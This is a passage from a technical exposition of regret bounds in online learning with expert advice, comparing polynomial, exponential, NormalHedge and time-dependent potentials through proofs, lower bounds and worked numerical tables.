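When all players in a game learn at once, deliberately violating the condition can help. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) constructs a special potential, adjusts each entry of its gradient according to how that action did in the previous round, and only then normalises. The result generally differs from the normalised original gradient, so it violates the Blackwell condition for some loss vectors. But if all m players of a fixed game follow this rule and observe the expected payoff of each of their N actions, no player's regret ever exceeds 96√m (2 + log N), however long they play. The constant is large enough that, for two players with 16 actions each, the bound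 is about 650, which exceeds the ordinary guarantee for exponential weights for roughly the first 300,000 rounds.

### What holds only in expectation

For randomised play, the equality holds for expected losses, but a single draw can violate the condition. In the zero-one example with outcome 1, drawing 0 gives the step (0, 1) and a weighted sum of ½, while drawing 1 gives (−1, 0) and −½. The mean is 0 because the environment had to choose the outcome without knowing the draw.

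The forecaster must choose which regrets to accumulate. If it accumulates expected regrets, the condition holds exactly in every round, and Theorem 2.1 bounds the regret computed from expected losses on every sequence. Only the step from expected to actual losses involves chance. With 16 actions and 10,000 rounds, exponential weights with the best learning rate guarantee an expected regret of at most about 118. To bound the actual regret with 99% confidence, we must add an even larger amount, about 152, for unlucky draws.

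Another advantage of accumulating expected regrets is that the forecaster's distribution then depends on past outcomes but not on its own past draws. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, for such forecasters, a bound on expected regret that holds for every outcome sequence fixed in advance also holds when the environment reacts to earlier draws, as an opponent in a repeated game can.

Hart and Mas-Colell's players accumulate the regrets that actually occurred, and the condition then holds for the expected step given the history of play. For regret matching with losses between 0 and 1, the expected sum of squares after n rounds is still at most nN, so the expected regret is at most √(nN). Hart and Mas-Colell use a law of large numbers for dependent random variables to show that the regret per round vanishes with probability 1. Their argument also covers opponents who react to earlier play.

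### The greedy forecaster

In symbols, the greedy forecaster predicts

p̂_t = argmin_p sup_y Φ(R_{t−1} + r_t),

where r_t depends on the prediction p and the outcome y. This controls the whole change in the potential, including the curvature term that the Blackwell condition leaves alone. If the loss is convex and the potential is convex and increasing, the quantity to minimise is convex in p, so standard numerical methods can find the minimum, though usually at a higher cost than taking an average.

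In some cases there is a formula. Let the outcomes be 0 or 1, and let the potential be exponential. For both the absolute loss and the square loss, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi derive

p̂_t = ½ + (1/(2η)) ln [ Σ e^{−ηL_{i,t−1} − ηℓ(f_{i,t}, 1)} / Σ e^{−ηL_{i,t−1} − ηℓ(f_{i,t}, 0)} ],

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The numerator is the total weight the experts would have if the outcome were 1, and the denominator is the total if it were 0. The forecaster only has to compute two sums over the experts, so the cost is again proportional to N.

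For the square loss, the greedy forecaster can keep the exponential potential from rising for η up to 2, while the weighted average forecaster can do so only up to ½. This makes the regret bound (ln N)/η four times smaller. With 16 experts, the bound falls from about 5.5 to about 1.4.

One round with η = 2 shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an expert with weight 0.9 predicts 0 and another with weight 0.1 predicts 1.

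| Forecaster | Prediction | Change in Φ if the outcome is 0 | Change in Φ if the outcome is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.100 | −0.035 | +0.057 |
| Greedy | 0.146 | −0.024 | −0.024 |

Both predictions satisfy the Blackwell condition, as does every prediction between about 0.05 and 0.32. The weighted average leaves the forecaster worse off if the less trusted expert is right, so the greedy prediction moves towards that expert until the two changes are equal. No formula based on the weighted average alone can do this in general, because the correction also depends on how the advice is spread around that average.

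The greedy prediction satisfies the Blackwell condition here because it keeps the potential from rising for every outcome. Any prediction that does this satisfies the condition when the potential is convex, because the inner product of the gradient and a step is then at most the change in the potential. Under the absolute loss, some rise is usually unavoidable, and the greedy prediction may then violate the condition, as 0.48 did in the weather example.

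The greedy forecaster is not always worth the extra computation. For the logarithmic loss, which is −ln p when the forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the greedy forecaster with η = 1 is identical to the exponentially weighted average forecaster. For the absolute loss the two differ, but the exponentially weighted average forecaster guarantees a regret of at most √((n/2) ln N). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no forecaster can improve on the constant in this bound when n and N are large.

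## Choosing the potential: polynomial or exponential

The forecaster can take its weights from the gradient of any smooth potential that increases with every regret, so it still has to choose one. The potential should stay close to the largest regret, because Theorem 2.1 bounds the regret only through the potential. It should also have as little curvature as possible, because the curvature determines how much the potential can rise in a round. These aims conflict because the largest regret has a sharp edge wherever two experts tie for it, and a smooth function that follows it closely has to curve sharply near that edge. The exponent p in the polynomial potential and the learning rate η in the exponential potential control this trade-off.

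### The polynomial potential

The polynomial potential is

Φ(u) = [Σ (u_i)₊^p]^{2/p},

with φ(x) = x₊^p, ψ(x) = x^{2/p} and p at least 2. The i-th entry of its gradient is

w_i = 2 (R_{i,t−1})₊^{p−1} / ‖(R_{t−1})₊‖_p^{p−2}.

The denominator is the same for every expert, so the weights are proportional to the positive regrets raised to the power p − 1. If there are two experts and the regrets towards them are 3 and 1, the weights are ¾ and ¼ for p = 2, and about 0.96 and 0.04 for p = 4. As long as some regret is positive, any expert whose corresponding regret is zero or negative gets no weight.

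To apply Theorem 2.1, we need a limit on C(r). The derivatives are ψ′(x) = (2/p) x^{−(p−2)/p} and φ″(x) = p(p − 1) x₊^{p−2}, so C(r) is the largest possible value of

2(p − 1) · Σ (u_i)₊^{p−2} r_i² / [Σ (u_i)₊^p]^{(p−2)/p}.

Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by a product of two norms, shows that the sum in the numerator is at most

[Σ (u_i)₊^p]^{(p−2)/p} · [Σ |r_i|^p]^{2/p}.

The factor that contains u cancels, which leaves C(r) ≤ 2(p − 1)‖r‖_p². If losses lie between 0 and 1, no entry of r exceeds 1 in size, so ‖r‖_p² ≤ N^{2/p}. The potential starts at zero, and no regret exceeds its square root. Hence

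regret ≤ √(n(p − 1)N^{2/p}).

For p = 2, this is the earlier bound √(nN). The factor √N arises because the potential adds up the regrets against all experts, although only the largest one matters. If all N regrets equal x > 0, then √Φ = N^{1/p}x. With 1,000 experts and p = 2, that is about 31.6x. A higher exponent brings √Φ closer to the largest regret, but it also makes the potential curve more, which produces the factor p − 1.

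The choice p = 2 ln N, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit to Claudio Gentile, roughly minimises the bound. It makes N^{2/p} equal to e, so that

regret ≤ √(ne(2 ln N − 1)).

With 1,000 experts, the rule p = 2 ln N gives p ≈ 13.8, and √Φ is at most 1.65 times the largest regret. Minimising the bound exactly would give p ≈ 12.7 but lower the bound by less than 1%. A high exponent is useful only if there are many experts. With seven or fewer, the bound increases with p, so p = 2 is best. The rule gives a smaller bound than p = 2 only with ten or more experts.

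In their own setting, Hart and Mas-Colell allow every exponent p strictly between 1 and infinity. At p = 1, the player would give equal probability to all actions with positive regret. In the limit of infinite p, the player would always choose the action with the largest regret, which is fictitious play. Their theorem excludes both extremes because the probabilities would jump, at p = 1 when a regret changes sign and in the infinite limit when a different action comes to have the largest regret.

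### The exponential potential

The exponential potential is Φ(u) = (1/η) ln Σ exp(ηu_i), and the entries of its gradient are

w_i = e^{ηR_{i,t−1}} / Σ e^{ηR_{j,t−1}} = e^{−ηL_{i,t−1}} / Σ e^{−ηL_{j,t−1}}.

The second equality holds because R_{i,t−1} = L̂_{t−1} − L_{i,t−1}, so every term contains the factor e^{ηL̂_{t−1}}, which cancels. The weights therefore depend on the experts' cumulative losses but not on the forecaster's.

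For this potential C(r) is at most η if losses lie between 0 and 1, and Theorem 2.1 gives, as before,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + nη/2.

The first term is the most by which the potential can exceed the largest regret, and the second is the total effect of the curvature over n rounds. Raising η decreases the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(2 ln N / n), which gives a bound of √(2n ln N).

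For many experts, the polynomial bound with p = 2 ln N is larger than this by a factor of about √e ≈ 1.65. The bounds are similar because the two potentials give similar weights. When the regrets are near a common value x, raising one by a small amount d multiplies its polynomial weight by about e^{(p−1)d/x}, so the polynomial forecaster behaves like an exponential one with learning rate (p − 1)/x. If p = 2 ln N and x has grown to √(2n ln N), this rate is roughly √(2 ln N / n), the same value as above. However, the polynomial forecaster's effective rate falls automatically as the regrets grow.

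### Recovering a factor of two

A direct analysis of exponential weights halves the bound. It uses Hoeffding's lemma, which states that for a random variable X between a and b and any real number s,

ln E[e^{sX}] ≤ s E[X] + s²(b − a)²/8.

The exponential function is convex, so moving all the probability to the endpoints a and b without changing the mean can only increase E[e^{s(X−E[X])}]. It is therefore enough to check a variable that takes only these two values. In that case, ln E[e^{s(X−E[X])}] is a function of s(b − a) that starts at zero with slope zero. Its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds ¼. By Taylor's theorem, the logarithm is then at most s²(b − a)²/8.

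The proof of the regret bound follows the total weight W_t = Σ e^{−ηL_{i,t}}, which starts at W_0 = N. After n rounds the total is at least the weight of the best expert, whose loss we write as L*_n. Therefore

ln(W_n/W_0) ≥ −ηL*_n − ln N.

For an upper limit, consider a single round and let X be the loss of an expert drawn at random according to the current weights. The ratio W_t/W_{t−1} is exactly E[e^{−ηX}]. Hoeffding's lemma with s = −η gives

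ln(W_t/W_{t−1}) ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8 ≤ −ηℓ(p̂_t, y_t) + η²/8.

The last step uses the convexity of the loss, since the loss of the average prediction is at most the average loss E[X]. Adding these inequalities over all rounds and combining them with the lower limit gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + nη/8.

With η = √(8 ln N / n), the bound is √((n/2) ln N), exactly half of √(2n ln N).

The factor of 2 comes from a term that the proof of Theorem 2.1 discards. For the exponential potential, the second-order term is η times the weighted average of the r_i² minus η times the square of the weighted average of the r_i, which equals η times the weighted variance of the instantaneous regrets. The proof drops the negative part, which leaves a mean square that can be as large as 1. But in any one round the instantaneous regrets all lie in an interval of length 1, because they differ only through the experts' losses,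 so their variance is at most ¼. Keeping the negative part limits the rise per round to η/8 instead of η/2. This makes the bound on the potential's total rise four times smaller and, after retuning η, halves the regret bound.

The sharper analysis also improves the bound for a forecaster that uses the smaller rate √(2 ln N / n). Inserting that rate into the Hoeffding bound gives 1.25 times the optimal value, rather than twice. In general, setting η too high or too low by a factor c multiplies the best bound by (c + 1/c)/2, so moderate errors in the rate increase the bound only a little.

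Published bounds also differ because papers assume different ranges for the losses. *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* assumes losses between −1 and 1, for which the optimal bound for exponential weights is √(2n ln N). The optimal bound for losses between 0 and 1 is half as large because the interval is half as long.

### A lower bound from coin tosses

For the absolute loss with outcomes 0 and 1, no forecaster can guarantee a regret bound of c√(n ln N) for all n and N if c is below √½ (Theorem 3.7 of the 2006 book). The proof doesn't require outcomes to be chosen in response to the forecaster's predictions.

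Suppose that fair coin tosses determine the outcomes. A forecaster that predicts p loses p or 1 − p with equal probability, so its expected loss is ½ per round and n/2 in total, whatever method it uses. Let each expert also predict by tossing a coin of its own. An expert's total loss then has mean n/2 and standard deviation ½√n. Every single expert is as useless as the forecaster, but the luckiest of them will have done better than n/2. For large n the total losses are approximately normal, and for large N the smallest of N independent normal variables lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. The expected regret is therefore about

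½√n · √(2 ln N) = √((n/2) ln N).

This is an average over random sequences, so the regret must be at least this large for at least one sequence of outcomes and advice.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the same argument for randomised play, with a random table of losses in place of outcomes and advice. It compares the result with the bound for Hedge (exponential weights with randomised play) and calls such a match "an extremely rare case".

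The constants in the upper and lower bounds match only in the limit. The expected maximum of 10 independent standard normal variables is about 1.54, while √(2 ln 10) is about 2.15. With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is therefore about 24 when coin tosses determine the losses, compared with the upper bound of 34. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, prove an explicit lower bound for n ≥ 7 and 2 ≤ N ≤ e^{n/3}. It has the right constant in the limit, but its correction terms make it positive only for more than about 27,000 experts.

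The coin-toss bound does not carry over to losses like the square loss, for which a forecaster can keep its regret below a constant however long the game lasts. Even for these losses, the regret generally has to grow with the logarithm of N. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi present a construction that, for eight experts, uses three blocks of n rounds. Each expert has a binary number from 000 to 111. In the first block, all experts with the same first digit give the same advice, so the forecaster in effect faces two experts. The second and third blocks group the experts by the second and third digits. Whichever group does better in each block, one expert belongs to the better group every time. The environment can therefore force at least three times the regret that it can force in one block with two experts. With N experts, the factor is log₂ N, rounded down.

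### When there are few experts

*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that exponential weights do not perform better than their guarantee, even for small N, where there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. For every fixed even number of experts, an opponent can force a regret that approaches this guarantee, √((n/2) ln N), as n grows. This holds for any constant learning rate and for any rate that decreases over time.

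The opponent splits the experts into two equal teams. For most of the game, the teams take turns losing 1. The forecaster starts each pair of rounds with equal weight on both teams and loses ½ when the first team loses. It then shifts weight to the other team just before that team loses. Over the pair, each expert loses 1 and the forecaster loses about 1 + η/4, so its regret grows by about η/8 per round. In the last n^{3/4} rounds, one expert loses nothing and all others lose 1 per round. The forecaster loses about another (ln N)/η before nearly all its weight has moved to that expert. The opponent thus forces both terms of the Hoeffding bound in the same game.

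Varying the rate freely from round to round can help only to a degree. Gravin and colleagues prove that, with an even number of experts, the opponent can still force at least two thirds of the same amount, even if the forecaster draws its rate at random.

Other potentials do better with few experts. Thomas Cover determined the optimal regret under the absolute loss for two experts, one always predicting 0 and the other always predicting 1. It is about √(n/(2π)), or 40 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 59 for exponential weights. *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* gives potentials whose regret bounds have the optimal leading term for two and three experts.

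One of its families, the heat potentials, is defined by the expected value of the largest regret after independent Gaussian noise is added to each regret. An expert's weight is the probability that its regret is the largest once the noise is added. The variance of the noise is proportional to the number of rounds left, so the forecaster spreads its weight early on and concentrates it near the end. The forecaster therefore has to know when the game ends. Rokhlin obtains potentials in a related way. He lets the number of rounds go to infinity, so that a partial differential equation describes the game, and shows that any function satisfying a suitable inequality version of that equation can serve as a potential.

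### The bounds in numbers

The table compares the guarantees for two sizes of problem, with losses between 0 and 1.

| Method and analysis | Bound | N = 10, n = 1,000 | N = 1,000, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, p = 2 | √(nN) | 100 | 3,162 |
| Polynomial, p = 2 ln N | √(ne(2 ln N − 1)) | 99 | 590 |
| Exponential, Theorem 2.1 | √(2n ln N) | 68 | 372 |
| Exponential, Hoeffding | √((n/2) ln N) | 34 | 186 |

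The choice of exponent hardly matters with 10 experts, but with 1,000 the bound for p = 2, √(nN), is 17 times the Hoeffding bound. Regret cannot exceed the number of rounds n, so the bound for p = 2 is informative only when there are more rounds than experts. With 1,000 experts, the bound for p = 2 ln N becomes informative after 35 rounds and the Hoeffding bound after 4.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and part of the difference between them comes from the analysis. The two exponential rows describe the same family of forecasters and differ only in the proof and the resulting choice of η. A polynomial forecaster's regret can also be well below its bound.

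### What each method needs

Exponential weights are simple to maintain. After each round, the forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by e^{−ηℓ}, where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The forecaster does not have to record its own losses.

Polynomial weights depend on the forecaster's own cumulative loss. Suppose two experts have cumulative losses of 3 and 5. A forecaster with a cumulative loss of 6 has regrets of 3 and 1, so with p = 2 its weights are ¾ and ¼. A forecaster with a cumulative loss of 5 has regrets of 2 and 0 and puts all its weight on the better expert. With η = 0.5, exponential weights are about 0.73 and 0.27 in both cases.

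The polynomial forecaster needs no learning rate. Its exponent p can be fixed at 2 or set to 2 ln N, which depends only on the number of experts N. Neither choice requires the horizon n or the scale of the losses, and the regret bound holds after every round. If every loss doubles, every regret doubles and the normalised weights stay the same. An exponential forecaster would have to halve its learning rate η to keep its weights unchanged. The best fixed η also depends on n, although the forecaster can vary η over time when n is unknown.

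*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) compares regret matching with exponential weights by writing both bounds with a free parameter η. For regret matching, one such form is 1/η + ηnN/4, which is at least √(nN) for every positive η. For exponential weights, the bound is (ln N)/η + ηn/8. The regret matching bound has 1 in place of ln N, but its second term has an extra factor of N. For regret matching, η appears only in the analysis, so the bound holds for the best η without tuning.

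Hedge's free parameter can also be an advantage over regret matching, which has none. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that tuning this parameter to a particular game can improve Hedge's performance significantly in practice.

*A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) also combines the two approaches, in a forecaster that weights each expert by its positive regret, as for p = 2, multiplied by its own learning rate. The analysis is simple and resembles the proof of Blackwell's theorem, but the bound again scales poorly with the number of experts. The paper suggests that higher exponents might fix this.

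### Four rounds by hand

An example with three actions and randomised play shows how the weights and potentials change over four rounds. The actions' losses in these rounds are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so each action loses 2 in total.

Regret matching starts from equal probabilities. The inner product in the table is ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t, and the ceiling is again the running total of Σ r_{i,t}².

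| Round | Probabilities | Expected loss | r_t | R_t | Inner product | Φ(R_t) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 0 | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| 3 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/6, 7/6, 1/6) | 0 | 1.42 | 2.42 |
| 4 | (1/9, 7/9, 1/9) | 7/9 | (7/9, −2/9, 7/9) | (17/18, 17/18, 17/18) | 0 | 2.68 | 3.68 |

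In round 4, for example, the gradient is (1/3, 7/3, 1/3), twice the positive part of (1/6, 7/6, 1/6). Its inner product with the step is 7/27 − 14/27 + 7/27 = 0.

After round 1, only the first action has positive regret, so the player puts all its probability on that action, which then loses. The player's expected losses sum to 53/18, or about 2.94, and its regret is 17/18, or about 0.94. The potential alone bounds the regret by √2.68 ≈ 1.64. This bound is √3 times the actual regret because all three regrets are equal and the potential includes each of them. The bound √(nN), which the player could compute before the game, is 3.46.

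The potential ends exactly 1 below its ceiling, and the whole gap comes from negative regrets. In round 2, for instance, the regret towards the second action rises from −1/3 to 2/3. The ceiling increases by 1, but the potential increases by only 4/9 because it does not change while the regret is negative.

For exponential weights with η = √(2 ln 3 / 4) ≈ 0.741 on the same losses, the inner product is again 0 in every round, and the potential starts at (ln 3)/η ≈ 1.482. The table gives two upper bounds on the potential. The increase per round is at most η/2 times the largest r_{i,t}² by Theorem 2.1, and at most η/8 by Hoeffding's lemma.

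| Round | Probabilities | Expected loss | R_t | Φ(R_t) | Ceiling, Theorem 2.1 | Ceiling, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.667 | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) | 1.570 | 1.647 | 1.575 |
| 2 | (0.512, 0.244, 0.244) | 0.756 | (0.423, 0.423, −0.577) | 1.646 | 1.859 | 1.668 |
| 3 | (0.404, 0.404, 0.192) | 0.404 | (−0.174, 0.826, −0.174) | 1.730 | 1.991 | 1.760 |
| 4 | (0.244, 0.512, 0.244) | 0.512 | (0.338, 0.338, 0.338) | 1.821 | 2.088 | 1.853 |

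The regret is about 0.34, roughly a third of regret matching's. After round 1, exponential weights still give the two losing actions almost half of the probability, so the algorithm loses less when the losses shift in round 2. The potential stays close to the Hoeffding upper bound throughout, so that analysis has little slack on these losses.

One short run is not enough to rank the methods, however. The losses in this example keep changing direction, which favours a player that reacts slowly. If the losses are (0, 1, 1) in all four rounds instead, regret matching moves all its probability to the first action after one round and incurs no further loss. The next table gives the regret on both sequences, including the regret of exponential weights with the rate √(8 ln 3 / 4) ≈ 1.482 from the Hoeffding analysis.

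| Method | Guarantee for n = 4, N = 3 | Regret, changing losses | Regret, constant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 3.46 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Exponential, η = 0.741 | 1.85 | 0.34 | 1.64 |
| Exponential, η = 1.482 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 1.10 |

If we compare regret matching with the slower exponential player, the three methods rank in opposite orders on the two sequences. The method with the best guarantee comes second on both.

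## When the number of rounds is unknown

The bound √((n/2) ln N) for exponential weights requires the forecaster to set η from the number of rounds n before the first round. A driver who chooses a route every morning cannot do this, because the driver doesn't know how many mornings there will be. If the forecaster fixes η without knowing n, the bound is (ln N)/η + nη/8, and the second term grows linearly with n. With 10 experts, the best η for 1,000 rounds is about 0.136, which gives a bound of 34. After 100,000 rounds, the same η gives a bound of about 1,710, while the best η for that many rounds would give 339.

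The regret itself can grow this fast. A forecaster with η = 0.136 has a regret of about 1,690 after 100,000 rounds against the alternating teams of Gravin, Peres and Sivan. With a fixed η, a lead of one round shifts the weights as much in round 100,000 as in round 2, although it means very little by then.

### A limit on smoothed best responses

Smooth fictitious play, which Fudenberg and Levine proposed, applies a fixed parameter λ to average regrets instead of total regrets. In its exponential form, each action gets a weight proportional to e^{λa}, where a is the player's average regret towards that action so far. In round t this is exponential weights with η = λ/(t − 1), which falls too fast. Suppose λ = 5, action A always loses 0, and action B always loses 0.25. From the second round on, the player gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e^{1.25}), or about 0.22, and so loses about 0.056 per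 round forever.

A larger λ reduces this permanent regret but does not remove it, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that a different smoothing formula would not remove it either. They consider strategies that depend only on the current average regrets. If such a strategy ignores the player's realised payoffs, adding the same constant to every regret leaves its choice unchanged. No strategy that ignores these payoffs can meet both of their conditions, which are that the potential is smooth and that the inner product of its gradient and the regret vector is positive whenever some regret is positive.

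The proof starts at the points whose largest regret is 0. The weights are nonnegative and the regrets at these points are zero or negative, so their inner product cannot be positive. By continuity it cannot be negative either, so it is 0. Every point on the ray from the origin through such a point also has largest regret 0, and the potential is constant along the ray, so the potential has a single value on the whole boundary formed by these points. If the strategy ignores realised payoffs, every level curve further out is a copy of the boundary, shifted equally in all coordinates. With two actions the boundary is a right-angled corner, so every level curve has a corner too. The potential then depends only on the largest regret, which gives fictitious play again.

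Rounding off the corner produces a level curve slightly outside the region without positive regret, and the average regrets may settle anywhere inside that curve. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the strategy can avoid this by using realised payoffs, as polynomial weights do, or by reducing the amount of smoothing over time.

### Restarting or lowering the rate

The simplest remedy is to restart the algorithm. The forecaster plays periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, tunes η to the length of each period, and resets all weights when a period ends. The total regret is at most the sum of the regrets in each period, because the best expert overall does no better in any period than that period's best expert. The bounds for the periods form a geometric series with ratio √2, and their sum is at most √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41 times the tuned bound for the whole game. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in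 *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, call restarting "clearly wasteful and probably not very practical", since the forecaster discards everything it has learned about the experts.

The forecaster can instead keep the weights and lower the rate gradually. For η_t = √(8 ln N / t), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that after every number of rounds n

regret ≤ 2√((n/2) ln N) + √((ln N)/8),

so the leading term is twice the tuned bound.

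A different argument gives a smaller constant. Divide the sum inside the exponential potential by N, so that the potential becomes

Φ_η(u) = (1/η) ln[(1/N) Σ e^{ηu_i}]

and starts at 0. This is a generalised mean of the regrets, and lowering η can only lower it. Changing the rate between rounds therefore never raises the potential, and by Hoeffding's lemma round t itself raises it by at most η_t/8. The largest regret exceeds the potential by at most (ln N)/η_n at the end, so

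regret ≤ (ln N)/η_n + (η_1 + … + η_n)/8.

Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, the rate η_t = √(4 ln N / t) gives a bound of √(n ln N), which is √2 times the tuned bound. By the same argument, the rate in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's theorem gives a bound 1.5 times the tuned one. According to Harvey and colleagues, no rate of the form c/√t can guarantee a bound below √(n ln N) in general.

The polynomial potential needs no adjustment because its bound holds after every round, but with p = 2 ln N the bound has a larger constant.

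| Method | Multiple of the tuned bound | N = 10, n = 1,000 | N = 1,000, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, η tuned to n | 1 | 34 | 186 |
| Restarts with doubled periods | 3.41 | 116 | 635 |
| η_t = √(8 ln N / t), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound | 2 | 68 | 373 |
| η_t = √(4 ln N / t) | 1.41 | 48 | 263 |
| Polynomial, p = 2 ln N | 2.9 to 3.3 | 99 | 590 |

### Potentials with a time term

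When η falls from round to round, the potential depends on time as well as on the regrets. One can also design that dependence directly, so that the potential never rises at all. Rokhlin gives the simplest construction, for a known horizon. Let s = t/n be the fraction of the game already played and x = R_t/√n the rescaled regret vector, and define

F(s, x) = c(1 − s) + Φ(x).

The constant c is again a limit on the second-order term ½ Σ Φ_{ij} r_i r_j for steps with entries between −1 and 1. In one round, s grows by 1/n and x moves by r/√n, so by Taylor's theorem F changes by

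−c/n + (∇Φ · r)/√n + (1/2n) Σ Φ_{ij} r_i r_j.

The Blackwell condition makes the middle term at most 0. The last term is at most c/n, and the first cancels it. F starts at c + Φ(0), and these bounds ensure that it never increases. At the end the time term is zero, so F equals Φ(x), which is at least the largest rescaled regret. With the exponential potential, 10 experts and the best rate, c and Φ(0) are both about 1.07. Half of F's starting value is therefore there to cover the effect of curvature, which is at most c/n in each round.

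Other functions of time and regret will do if they satisfy two requirements. At the end of the game, F must be at least the largest rescaled regret. Before the end, it must satisfy a differential inequality:

−∂F/∂s ≥ ½ Σ F_{ij} r_i r_j

for every step that the opponent can force against a suitable conforming prediction. In words, the passing of time must lower F at least as fast as the curvature can raise it.

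Rokhlin derives this inequality by treating the final regret under optimal play by both sides as a function of the current time and regrets, and expanding it over one round. The first-order term has size 1/√n, while the time and curvature terms have size 1/n. For large n, the time and curvature terms are too small to offset a positive first-order term, so the forecaster must first satisfy the Blackwell condition, which keeps that term from being positive. The time and curvature terms then have to balance each other.

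Kobzar, Kohn and Wang, in *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, also reverse the inequality to obtain lower bounds. Their opponent draws the losses at random, with the same mean for every expert, so the forecaster's expected loss doesn't depend on the weights it chooses. If the potential satisfies the reversed inequality, its starting value is a lower bound on the regret, up to an error term. When the number of experts N is even, one such opponent picks half of them at random to lose in each round. Compared with independent coin tosses, this multiplies the leading term of the lower bound by √(1 + 1/(N − 1)), an increase of about 5% for 10 experts.

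For three experts and losses between 0 and 1, the optimal leading term of the regret is √(8n/(9π)), or about 53 for n = 10,000 rounds, compared with the 74 that exponential weights guarantee. The potential that achieves this, which Kobzar and colleagues call the max potential, has a smaller leading term than exponential weights for up to seven experts. With more than seven, its bound is worse because it grows like √N, where N is the number of experts.

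### NormalHedge

These potentials count down to a known end. NormalHedge, which Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009), in *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, introduced, has a scale that grows with the regrets instead. The forecaster does not have to choose a horizon, a rate or an exponent. Each expert has the potential

φ_i = exp( (R_i)₊² / (2c) ),

which equals 1 if the regret R_i is zero or negative. After every round the forecaster does the following.

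1. Update the regret vector.
2. Find the scale c at which the average of φ_1, …, φ_N equals e ≈ 2.718.
3. Give expert i a weight proportional to (R_i)₊ φ_i.

The average potential falls as c increases, so a simple numerical search finds the right c. If none of the regrets is positive, no such c exists, and the continuous-time version in *A method for Hedging in continuous time* (2009) then gives all experts equal weight. For a fixed c, the weights in step 3 are proportional to the gradient of the total potential, so they satisfy the Blackwell condition.

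Suppose two experts have regrets 3 and 1. The average potential equals e at c ≈ 3.10, and the weights are about 0.92 and 0.08. Polynomial weights with p = 2 would be 0.75 and 0.25. If the regrets are 30 and 10, c becomes 100 times larger and the weights stay the same, so the scale of the losses does not affect the weights.

The regret bound follows from step 2. The potentials sum to Ne, so none of them can exceed Ne. Taking logarithms gives (R_i)₊²/(2c) ≤ 1 + ln N, and hence

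regret ≤ √(2c(1 + ln N)).

It remains to limit the growth of c. The first-order effect of a round on the total potential is at most 0, so c only has to offset the curvature. Once c is large compared with a single step, a second-order expansion shows that, for losses between 0 and 1, c grows in one round by at most about

1 + c Σ φ_i / Σ R_i² φ_i,

where both sums run over the experts with positive regret. Since R_i² = 2c ln φ_i for these experts, the denominator is 2c Σ φ_i ln φ_i. The average of all φ_i is e and the function z ln z is convex, so the average of φ_i ln φ_i is at least e. The fraction is therefore at most ½, and c grows by at most about 3/2 per round. For large n the bound thus approaches √(3n(1 + ln N)).

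With 1,000 experts, the limiting formula gives a bound about 2.6 times the tuned exponential bound, so exponential weights with a falling learning rate have the better guarantee against the single best expert. Chaudhuri and colleagues' bound for a finite number of rounds is much looser: for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds it is about 2,400, compared with 487 from the limiting formula.

NormalHedge has an advantage when many experts are good. The ε-quantile regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the εN-th best expert, for example the 50th best of 1,000 for ε = 0.05. At least εN experts have potentials as large as that expert's, so its potential is at most e/ε, and the bound on the ε-quantile regret becomes √(2c(1 + ln(1/ε))). This bound holds for all ε at once. Exponential weights can achieve a similar bound for one chosen ε, but the learning rate then depends on ε.

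If every expert appears ten times, the average potential and the predictions of NormalHedge stay the same, but a learning rate or exponent based on N changes. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates with 126 distinct actions, many copies of each, and 32,768 rounds. When several actions were good, the regret of exponential and polynomial weights rose with the number of copies. When only one action was good, the copies helped these two methods, because the larger N led them to put more weight on the leader.

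### What an unknown horizon costs with two experts

For two experts, the effect of not knowing n on the optimal regret is known exactly. With a known horizon, the optimum is Cover's √(n/(2π)), about 0.399√n, and *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret exceeds this value by at most 1.3. Harvey and colleagues prove that the best possible bound that holds after every round is (γ/2)√n ≈ 0.653√n, where γ ≈ 1.307 is a constant from the study of Brownian motion. For 10,000 rounds, the optimum rises from 40 to 65 when the horizon is unknown. The bound for exponential weights with a falling rate is 83.

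Their algorithm uses a potential Q(t, g) of the time t and the gap g between the experts' total losses. The expert that is behind gets the probability

½ [Q(t, g + 1) − Q(t, g − 1)].

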